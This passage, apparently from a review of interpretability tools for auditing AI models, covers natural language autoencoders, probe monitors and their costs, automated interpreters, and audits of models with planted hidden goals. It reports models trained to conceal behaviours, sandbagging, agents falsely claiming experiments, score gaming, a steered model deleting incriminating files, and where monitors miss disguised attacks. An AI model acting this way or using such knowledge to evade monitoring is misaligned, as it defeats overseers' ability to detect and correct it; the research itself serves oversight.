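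An autoencoder trained on one model may also become less reliable when that model changes. Developers often fine-tune models (train them a little more for a particular purpose), and training a new autoencoder for each version would be expensive. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an existing natural language autoencoder could be reused on lightly fine-tuned copies of its model. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model they tried.

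*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more direct test on twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. Autoencoders trained on the original models produced the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. This would be useful to an auditor, who can read many positions and look for words that recur. However, the models had been trained to hint at the word constantly, and an auditor would have far fewer chances to find a secret that rarely came up in a model's processing.

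### Whether readouts in words are invented

Faithfulness is a particular problem for natural language autoencoders, because their descriptions read like reports of what a model is thinking. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that rebuilding the activations from a description shows only that the description identifies them. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents.

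Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked how much of the text in these descriptions is true. They took the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models and had a language model split each description into claims and compare them with the passage the studied model was reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported by the passage. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names.

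Yet the same descriptions were informative enough that another language model, given only a description, could pick the passage's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Both results are possible because a description can get the theme and the last few words right while inventing nearly everything else.

More training may lead autoencoders to produce more unsupported claims. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for Anthropic's models, so the increase may depend on the model or the details of training.

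*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that separates truth from reconstruction more sharply. Before the main training, the autoencoder learns to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. The researchers instead told Claude to make false statements, and then trained the autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way:

| Claude's initial guesses | Final reconstruction score | Share of final claims that were plausible |
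|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

So an autoencoder can score almost as well even when nearly everything in its descriptions is false. This may be partly because Claude still quoted the last word of the passage correctly when told to lie, and the end of a description contributes most to reconstruction. Training did remove irrelevant material. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

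The experiment used a small model and less data than Anthropic used. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did considerably better. Its claims were plausible 64% of the time when they were about a text's theme, 28% when they were about people, places and other named things, and 24% when they were about details. Yet its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, which is another sign that the score doesn't measure truth.

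All these tests compare descriptions with the text the model was reading, so they don't test the most important claims, which are about the model's thoughts. If a model silently suspects that it is being evaluated, a description that mentions the suspicion will count as unsupported even though it is right. But the suspicion might instead belong to the verbalizer, the copy of the model that writes the descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results in which descriptions drew on the verbalizer's own processing instead of that of the model it was supposed to describe. A related objection is that the verbalizer may reconstruct the text from the activations and then comment on it, as any reader could.

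Causal tests provide some evidence that the descriptions reflect the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the model switched to "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time. In another test, they steered the model towards or away from representing that it was being evaluated. Mentions of evaluation in the descriptions rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations, including some where the model wrote nothing about being tested.

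Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, since these are more often true. Other researchers are changing the training. Lek and colleagues' version kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) rebuild the source text from the activations, then have a separate model answer questions about it. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best earlier method, and people can inspect the rebuilt text. But because the answers come from that text, the method seems less suited to finding thoughts that the text doesn't contain.

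### How reliable is reliable enough

The standard a tool has to meet depends on what people do with its output:

| Use | What the tool has to achieve | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | Right often enough to repay the effort of checking | Time spent on a false lead |
| Monitoring | Known rates of misses and false alarms that stay stable as inputs change | A missed incident or an unnecessary review |
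| Clearing a model for release | No serious problem missed anywhere in the model | The release of a misaligned model |

Natural language autoencoders already seem good enough to suggest hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Many of the descriptions' details were probably false, but this didn't matter because the researchers could confirm the hypothesis by looking at the data.

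A monitor can rely on a mere association, provided that the association persists, because it doesn't have to explain anything. But developers do need to measure its error rate. In the tests for whether a model suspected it was being evaluated, the autoencoder's descriptions flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. At that 4% rate, a monitor checking a million conversations a day would flag 40,000 for people or other models to review. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Developers would need much more data before they could rely on such a monitor, and would have to measure its error rate again whenever the model or its users changed.

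Clearing a model requires a different kind of claim. Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, grades interpretability in eight levels, starting with what he calls best-case transparency, which means understanding particular parts of a model. Worst-case transparency means being able to say whether the model has some property anywhere in it. If D(n) stands for "part n of the model is used for deception", the two kinds of question are

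best case: is D(n) true of this particular n?

worst case: is there any n for which D(n) is true?

The multiple-choice study answers a best-case question. It identifies one feature that makes a model give wrong answers, and that finding would still be correct if the model contained a hundred others. Answering "no" to a worst-case question depends on coverage as well as faithfulness. Suppose a model has a billion features, one of them is dangerous, and researchers have found a random 30 million. The chance that they have found the dangerous one is 3%. If they found all billion, but the descriptions made one harmless feature in 10,000 look dangerous, they would have 100,000 false alarms to investigate.

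Hubinger's highest levels add two more requirements. The tools have to work on models that are actively trying to deceive them, and they have to keep working when developers use them in training. He thought developers might not need the eighth level, which combines all the requirements. If they had worst-case tools that could withstand training and worked on models that weren't yet deceptive, they could prevent deception from developing and would never have to find it in a model that was hiding it. Even that standard is much higher than any the tools described here have met.

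Amodei's long-term hope is for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it alongside other methods. This is a less strict aim than a worst-case guarantee. The scan could miss some problems and still reduce the risk, as long as it caught some of the misaligned models that pass other tests.

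## Whether the tools are affordable at scale

An interpretability tool that catches misaligned models will help only if developers can afford to use it. They have to pay to build it for a particular model, run it on the interactions they want to check, and have a person or another AI system interpret the output. Some of these steps can be cheaper than others. For example, a probe costs very little to build and run, but someone still has to review its alarms.

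### Building a tool for each model

The best public figures on how much compute it takes to build these tools come from Google DeepMind. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2, a family of open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They covered every layer of the two smaller models and a few layers of the largest. The autoencoders contain more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap. The project used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3.

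It also filled about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of disk space, because the team saved the models' activations as training data. Activations from just one place in the 9-billion-parameter model, for 8 billion tokens of text, took about 100,000 gigabytes. Even so, the team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them once.

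A frontier developer can probably afford to train autoencoders on its own models. If a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens and then collects activations from 8 billion tokens, the model processes less than a thousandth as much text as it did in training, although training the autoencoders takes further compute. Researchers outside the industry have much less to spend, which is why Lieberum and colleagues released their autoencoders publicly.

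Developers have to pay for new tools with each new model. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained separate tools for each of the five sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Most features carry over from a base model to its chat version, so the researchers saved some work on the chat versions by training the base models' autoencoders a little more on conversations.

Tools that follow features across layers are harder to scale up. Researchers used one such tool, a replacement model called a cross-layer transcoder, for the Dallas prompt. Its features can affect every later layer, so it needs weights for every pair of layers, and doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of weights. In a simple implementation, the computation also quadruples, although McDougall and colleagues used software that reduced this to about double. Google DeepMind's (2025) release of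 tools for the whole Gemma 3 family includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

Probes are much cheaper to build. Developers can train a simple one on tens to hundreds of labelled examples, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026). Real examples of the behaviours they most want to monitor are scarce, so developers usually ask a language model to write synthetic ones.

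A probe can also keep working after small changes to its model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the new versions. Duan measured the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Storing the weights less precisely, which makes a model cheaper to run, lowered this chance by at least 5 percentage points in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%.

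When a probe was damaged, the information it detected was usually still in the activations but had moved to a different direction. Realigning the new activations with the old ones fixed all 111 damaged cases that Duan tried to repair, and it requires no new labels. Developers should therefore recheck their probes whenever they fine-tune a model, but they may not have to rebuild them.

### Running a monitor on every interaction

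One way to monitor a language model is to have a second one read everything users send to the first. If the second model is about as capable, this can double the cost of the service. A probe avoids most of this expense because it uses activations the first model has already computed.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compares probes with language models for detecting users who ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The best probes made about as few errors overall as the language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since used such probes in public versions of Gemini.

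| Monitor | False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | Misses on short attacks | Misses on attacks hidden in very long prompts | Misses on attacks disguised in a story | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
| The probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.7% |
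| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |

The overall error is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as misses, because nearly all users are harmless.

The simple probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages its scores over all the tokens. The long prompts typically contained hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a short harmful request hardly changed the average. The chosen probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It was trained only on short prompts, which saved money because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

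Combining the two kinds of monitor worked better than using either alone. In a cascade, the probe decides the clear cases and sends the rest to a language model:

- If the probe's score is at or below a low threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is at or above a high threshold, the system treats it as an attack.
- If the score is in between, the language model decides.

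A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic has had similar savings. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used language models to screen conversations for dangerous requests, which added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude. In the next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to compute. According to the paper, the system refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

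These results show that companies can afford to run a probe on every interaction. Google's and Anthropic's systems look for users with harmful aims, so the results are not evidence that a probe can catch a misaligned model. Training examples of a model with aims of its own may be harder to find than examples of harmful users.

Running probes on a live service also takes some engineering. Commercial systems process many users' requests at once, so the software has to track which activations belong to which user. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a tool that does this and lets developers decide whether a probe can stop an answer midway or only observe it. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found that reading the activations slowed the model by at most 0.067%.

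Other internal methods take too much compute to run all the time. A natural language autoencoder uses a full copy of the model to write a paragraph about the activations at a single token. If each paragraph is 100 tokens long, describing every token of an answer means generating about 100 times as much text as the answer. Developers could still use the autoencoder on interactions that a probe has flagged.

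### Reading what comes out

For the most detailed tools, the scarcest resource has been people's time. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that it took "a few hours of human effort" to understand a traced circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. Experts earned $70 an hour for taking part in *DECODE* (2026), a study of automatic feature labels, and at that rate each prompt would cost $210. Modern models write thousands of words of reasoning on a hard problem, so the circuits that people most want to understand would probably take much longer.

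Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson, writing in the same collection of updates as Ayonrinde and Lindsey, tried averaging a model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation before applying a sparse autoencoder. If a turn has 500 tokens with 50 active features each, this reduces 25,000 activations to 50.

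The averaged features better described what mattered in a turn. When a model wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the top averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But averaging removed detail. Using the averaged features, the judge picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones.

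A monitor's output is simpler to read, but there may be far too much of it. Suppose ten out of a million interactions are harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. It would raise 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Detecting all ten harmful interactions would add only one real alarm, whereas halving the false alarm rate would remove about 500 false ones.

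A slower second check can make this manageable. Suppose that a person's review costs $5 per alarm, and that an AI agent can investigate an alarm for 50 cents. The agent confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Alarms that people review | Real alarms among them | Cost of the second check | Cost of human review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
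| Monitor alone | 1,009 | 9 | $0 | $5,045 | $5,045 |
| Monitor and second check | 58 | 8 | $505 | $290 | $795 |

The second check cuts the cost by 84%, but it also dismisses about one of the nine real alarms. Using the agent on all million interactions would cost $500,000, so the cheap monitor makes the expensive check affordable. For a service with a billion interactions a day, the savings could determine whether human review is possible. If each review took five minutes, the service would need about 10,500 full-time reviewers with the monitor alone, but about 600 with both checks.

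Real false alarm rates can be higher than 0.1%. The chosen Gemini probe's rate on ordinary coding prompts was 0.7%, which would mean about 7,000 false alarms in a million interactions. Low rates are also hard to establish, because developers need about 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarms to be 95% confident that a monitor's rate is below 0.1%.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* used fewer examples to test a method that was supposed to set an alarm threshold only when there was 95% confidence that false alarms would stay within a limit. With 23 harmless examples, the method couldn't set a threshold even for a limit of 10%. With 100 examples from a different test, it set one for that limit, but 18.7% of the new harmless cases then set off the alarm. The experiments didn't measure the cost of human review, so they don't show whether such monitors are worth using overall.

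### Language models as interpreters

The main proposal for reducing human work is to have language models do it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the standard method. Researchers run the model being studied on a large body of text and record which passages activate each feature. A language model then reads some of those passages and writes a short label for the feature.

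Researchers score the label by giving it to another language model with a mix of passages and asking which ones activate the feature. If the model is right about 45 of 50 passages, the label scores 90%. Tigges and colleagues used a similar test to check their descriptions of neurons.

This method has trouble with rare features. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2, an average of 15% never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a language model had no examples of them to read. The share fell to 1% when researchers used text closer to the autoencoder's training data. A feature for deceiving an auditor might be rare too, since ordinary web text would seldom activate it.

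Labelling features is cheap, but checking the labels costs more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $5 to label 540 features and another $45 to score the labels. At that rate, labelling and scoring the 30 million features in Gemma Scope would cost about $2.8 million. If Amodei is right that even a small model may have a billion concepts, doing the same for all of them would cost about $93 million.

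The price also depends heavily on which language model writes the labels. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates that labelling every feature in one GPT-2 collection would cost $65 with GPT-4o-mini and $1,088 with the larger GPT-4o. Paying more seems to improve the labels. *FADE* (2025), which measures how well labels fit their features, found that labels from more capable models scored higher on nearly every measure.

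AI agents can go further and run experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system with two parts. One searches for features related to a request, such as "Spanish" or "explosives", by comparing which features are active on different groups of prompts. The other starts with a feature's label, writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and checks which ones do. It then revises the label and tries again.

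The first label for one feature was about expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent's tests showed that informal French activated it. For another feature, labels about computer code and about scientific writing did equally well, so the agent reported that no single label fitted.

A refined label ranked first for 64% of features when a small language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the labels, and for 79% to 83% when the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because up to four refined labels competed against one original. If all five had been equally good, a refined one would have come first 80% of the time by chance. The French example is better evidence that the experiments help, because it shows a specific mistake they corrected.

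Agents can also improve the tools. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. One of these probes was about as accurate as the researchers' own best designs.

### Who checks the interpreter

If an AI system does the interpretability work, people have to know whether to trust it. A second AI system could check the first, but then people would have to trust the second. According to *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, automation won't advance the field unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, and they don't yet have tools to evaluate the automated evaluators.

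An interpreter can be careless or deliberately misleading, and carelessness is already common enough to matter. The talk describes agents that claimed to have tested the effect of removing part of a model, although their code showed they hadn't. Systems that pursue a score can also exploit flaws in how it is calculated. When Kramár and colleagues had AlphaEvolve search for prompts that would get past Gemini's safeguards, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because a missing answer counted as a success.

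Researchers have proposed several ways to check an interpreter:

- **Repeating its work.** The talk's framework checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when someone reruns them, and whether its findings hold in new cases. This would expose an experiment that never took place, but not a badly chosen one.
- **Comparing it with known answers.** Researchers can give an agent a problem that experts have already solved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) did this for six circuits, and the agent seemed to do about as well as the experts. But it might have remembered the published answers or guessed them, and the experts' own explanations were sometimes subjective or incomplete.
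- **Testing its predictions.** An explanation should predict what happens on new inputs and when researchers change the model. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger complained that automatic labels usually rely only on examples where a feature was active, and argued that researchers should use far more experiments that change activations.
- **Using a weaker model that people trust.** A less capable model may be too limited to deceive people, so it can check the work of a stronger one.
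- **Having people check a sample.** In *DECODE*, three experts inspected selected features from a set of 16,384 and diagnosed what was wrong with their labels. The software then extended each expert's judgements to the rest of the set.

Tests against known answers are more useful when the answer can't be in the agent's training data, as when researchers give a model a secret goal. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes another test, which needs no expert answer. If an explanation gives two components the same role, swapping them shouldn't change what the model does.

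A high prediction score shows only that a label fits the passages in the test, not that the feature does anything important in the model, as Heap and colleagues' results for random networks illustrate.

The proposal to use weaker models comes from AI control. Kramár and colleagues describe an arrangement by Greenblatt and others that combines weak models people trust, strong models they don't, and people, who are trustworthy but expensive. The combination can do better than any one of them alone. For interpretability, a strong model could write the explanations and a weak one could check their predictions, since checking a prediction is often easier than finding the explanation behind it. But the results from *FADE* suggest that a weaker model is also a worse interpreter. It might confirm everything an explanation predicts without noticing what the explanation leaves out.

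Checking a random sample of labels can expose carelessness but will probably miss a targeted lie. If an interpreter gets 1% of its labels wrong, a person who checks 300 random labels has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If it falsifies only one label out of 30 million, a person who checks 1,000 has a 1 in 30,000 chance of finding it. Scoring every label automatically would help, because a false label usually leads to false predictions. But a clever interpreter could write a label that describes all the common cases correctly and leaves out the one that matters.

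The interpreter would need a reason to sabotage the investigation, and most current evidence is about mistakes instead. The danger is greater if the interpreter is a copy of the model being investigated, or closely related to it, because whatever made one misaligned may have affected the other. Using an older model, or one from another developer, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that how far people can automate interpretability depends on whether they can verify progress automatically. It predicts useful automation, but perhaps only for safety problems with a clearly specified objective. Unlike showing that a model has no hidden aims, finding the cause of a known bad behaviour fits this description, because developers can remove the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour stops.

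Explanations can also make human checking easier. Oxford AIGI (2026), a research group on AI governance, proposes judging an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice when something is wrong. In its example, a doctor using an AI system's prediction needs to know what led to the prediction in medical terms, rather than be given an argument for believing it. By this standard, an automated auditor that reports deception should identify the activations, experiments or training documents that support its conclusion. When an auditor reports finding nothing, people have much less to examine and must rely on its record in tests where researchers knew what was there to find.

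## Whether internal methods find what other methods miss

Looking inside a model during an audit is worth the extra effort only if it reveals things that an easier investigation would miss. Researchers can test this by giving two groups of investigators the same model and the same amount of time, letting only one group use the internal tool, and comparing what they find. Few comparisons are this well controlled. People who have a model's weights usually have its training data too, and a tool can look good because nobody tried hard with the alternative. The clearest evidence comes from models in which researchers have planted a flaw, because they know what the investigators should find.

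### One model with a hidden goal

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to please its grader instead of its users. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The preferences ranged from harmless ones, such as liking recipes that include chocolate, to harmful ones, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the 52 and hide that it was doing so.

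*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes how four teams investigated the model without knowing about its hidden goal, and three of them discovered it. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. This is weak evidence for internal tools. If one team was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. The fourth team also lacked the training data, which contained documents that pointed to the hidden goal.

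Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents and gave them a sparse autoencoder. The agents succeeded when the autoencoder's training text included the invented documents, and failed when it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worried that the autoencoder was acting as a complicated search engine for those documents.

They removed this possibility by training a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general text only. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited known flaws in reward models. Agents that could only talk to the model and use the natural language autoencoder sometimes succeeded. With earlier tools, agents had not reliably succeeded without training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and descriptions of the model's activations then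 mentioned "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

The natural language autoencoder did better partly because it starts as a copy of the model under investigation, so it inherits some of what that model learned from the invented documents. A developer auditing its own model would have the same advantage. But the tool added nothing when agents could search just the text from the first stage of training. They typed something like "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The tool also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

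The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not what explained them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew which layer to use from earlier work on this model. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have to try several.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

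Results from one model may not hold for others, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One copy flattered its users, for example, and another quietly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. Copies often confessed when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to. They planted each behaviour using either documents about the model or example conversations, then applied either milder or harsher training against confessing, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

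An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if at least one guess was correct.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
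| User sampling, with a helper model writing the inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format. User sampling makes it write what the user would say next. Both can bring out information that the model has learned not to reveal as an assistant. The large gains came from the helper model, which wrote many varied inputs and tried them all. Without it, agents often didn't use the techniques or used them badly. A study that compared an internal tool with the unassisted versions of these techniques would have made behavioural methods look much weaker than they are.

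Steering towards honesty, the only internal tool in the table, did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The researchers also tested a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, and the logit lens, an older method related to the Jacobian lens. Whether the five internal tools helped depended on how the model was trained. With the milder training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for flaws taught through documents, but the rate stayed at about 34% for flaws taught through conversations. With the harsher training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points for both kinds of flaw. The four groups of models are equally large, so the gains and losses almost cancel, and across all 56 models the average internal tool did about as well as chatting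 alone.

One model was sceptical of AI regulation but hid it. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 investigations of this model by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles led to 14 successes, but prefilling and text completion with the helper each led to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no internal tool helped the agent investigate it. In user sampling, the model was made to write the user's messages, and it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This method led to success in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations.

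An internal tool can also produce the right clue and still not help. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent investigating the model kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such clues.

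The benchmark may also understate how useful the internal tools are, because all of them except steering read activations from 50 general prompts about the model. If a behaviour appears only in a certain situation and none of the prompts resembles that situation, the activations may contain little sign of the behaviour. An auditor who had already seen something suspicious could instead read the activations at that point, as the agents did with the chocolate recipe.

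Other experiments with planted flaws give clearer evidence for internal access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which behavioural access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. They also cite work by Minder and colleagues, who gave an AI agent a model's activations from before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. This method needs a copy of the earlier model, which a developer always has but an outside auditor may not.

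### Why a planted flaw may be easier to find

Minder and colleagues also found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may be spread much more widely, so a tool that finds planted flaws could miss it. Planted flaws are even easier to find when the model is trained on documents that describe them, because a tool that reads out words can pick up the description. The internal tools in AuditBench helped most on models trained this way, but a flaw that arises by accident would not come with 40,000 documents describing it.

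Planted flaws can also be unrealistically hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues penalised their models for confessing, but a model that develops a flaw by accident may never have been trained to hide it. Before that training, asking the model was often enough to reveal the flaw. Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw best resembles those of future models, so a tool that works on only one kind deserves little confidence.

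### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Nobody knows in advance what flaws a real model has, so investigators have to look for findings that several methods support. The best-known example is in Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. The company gave the model 100 scenarios that tempted it to act badly, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, had acted badly about 11% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in more than 80% of cases it wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

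The researchers also had evidence from the model's internals that it was getting better at noticing tests. Over the later stages of training, features such as one for fake or suspicious content became more active on tests of misalignment. The model might therefore have scored perfectly because it suspected it was being tested, rather than because of its values.

To find out how much the suspicion mattered, they collected 14 directions that might represent it. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder and had labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

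The researchers then steered the model away from each of the 14 directions, strongly enough to affect its behaviour but not enough to make its answers incoherent. In every case, the model mentioned tests less often. With some directions, it also began to take misaligned actions, in at most 8 to 9% of cases. With most of the others, it did so in 1 to 5% of cases or not at all.

In one scenario, a compliance scan was about to expose that the model had been cheating the company it worked for. Without steering, the model refused to delete the incriminating files. When the researchers steered it away from the idea that it was being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unsteered response did not mention a test, so reading it would not have revealed any suspicion of one.

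The effect was smaller or absent in two other sets of tests:

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with a temptation | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Scenarios about financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

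### Whether the steering caused the misbehaviour

Steering interferes with a model's computation, so it might produce bad behaviour that the model would never show otherwise. To test this, Anthropic steered the same model along ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. None of the roughly one thousand responses was misaligned, so general damage from steering is unlikely to explain the bad behaviour.

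The random features don't rule out that a direction represents both suspicion of tests and ethical caution, in which case steering against it would weaken both. Anthropic could not exclude this but considered it less likely, because neither the prompts nor the feature labels referred to good or bad behaviour. The financial crime results are some further evidence against it, since a model that had lost its ethical caution should have misbehaved there too. But when the steered model deleted the files, it didn't reason about the decision, which unsteered models usually do when they misbehave. It may have been acting without thinking rather than showing what it would do in a real situation.

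Suspicion may also help a model recognise harmful requests. Anthropic found that steering Claude Opus 4.6 in the same way modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's two possible explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in ordinary conversations than the tests suggest, or it might be just as suspicious of real requests for harmful help, in which case steering removes a protection that the model would still have in real use. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be very difficult to test which explanation is right.

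The experiment can't precisely measure Sonnet 4.5's real rate of misalignment, although people sometimes quote its 8% result as that rate. The 8% is the highest result from 14 directions, at strengths the researchers chose partly to make the effects visible. If every direction had a true rate of 3%, and the results were independent, there would be about a one in seven chance that at least one would reach 8% by luck. The unsteered result of 0 out of 100 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

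The model had probably improved as well. Even the most effective steering left its misbehavior rate below Sonnet 4's 11%. The gap was much larger on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more than 40% of the time. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 responded more strongly to the same steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4, which suggests that later training improved the model's behavior for reasons unrelated to tests. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in situations it could not have told apart from real use.

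This case is good evidence that internal methods can add something, but not that they were needed to notice the problem, since anyone who read the transcripts would have seen the model discussing tests. Steering showed that the model's suspicion of being tested affected its behaviour, and roughly how much, which the transcripts alone could not show.

### Suspicion that later models didn't write down

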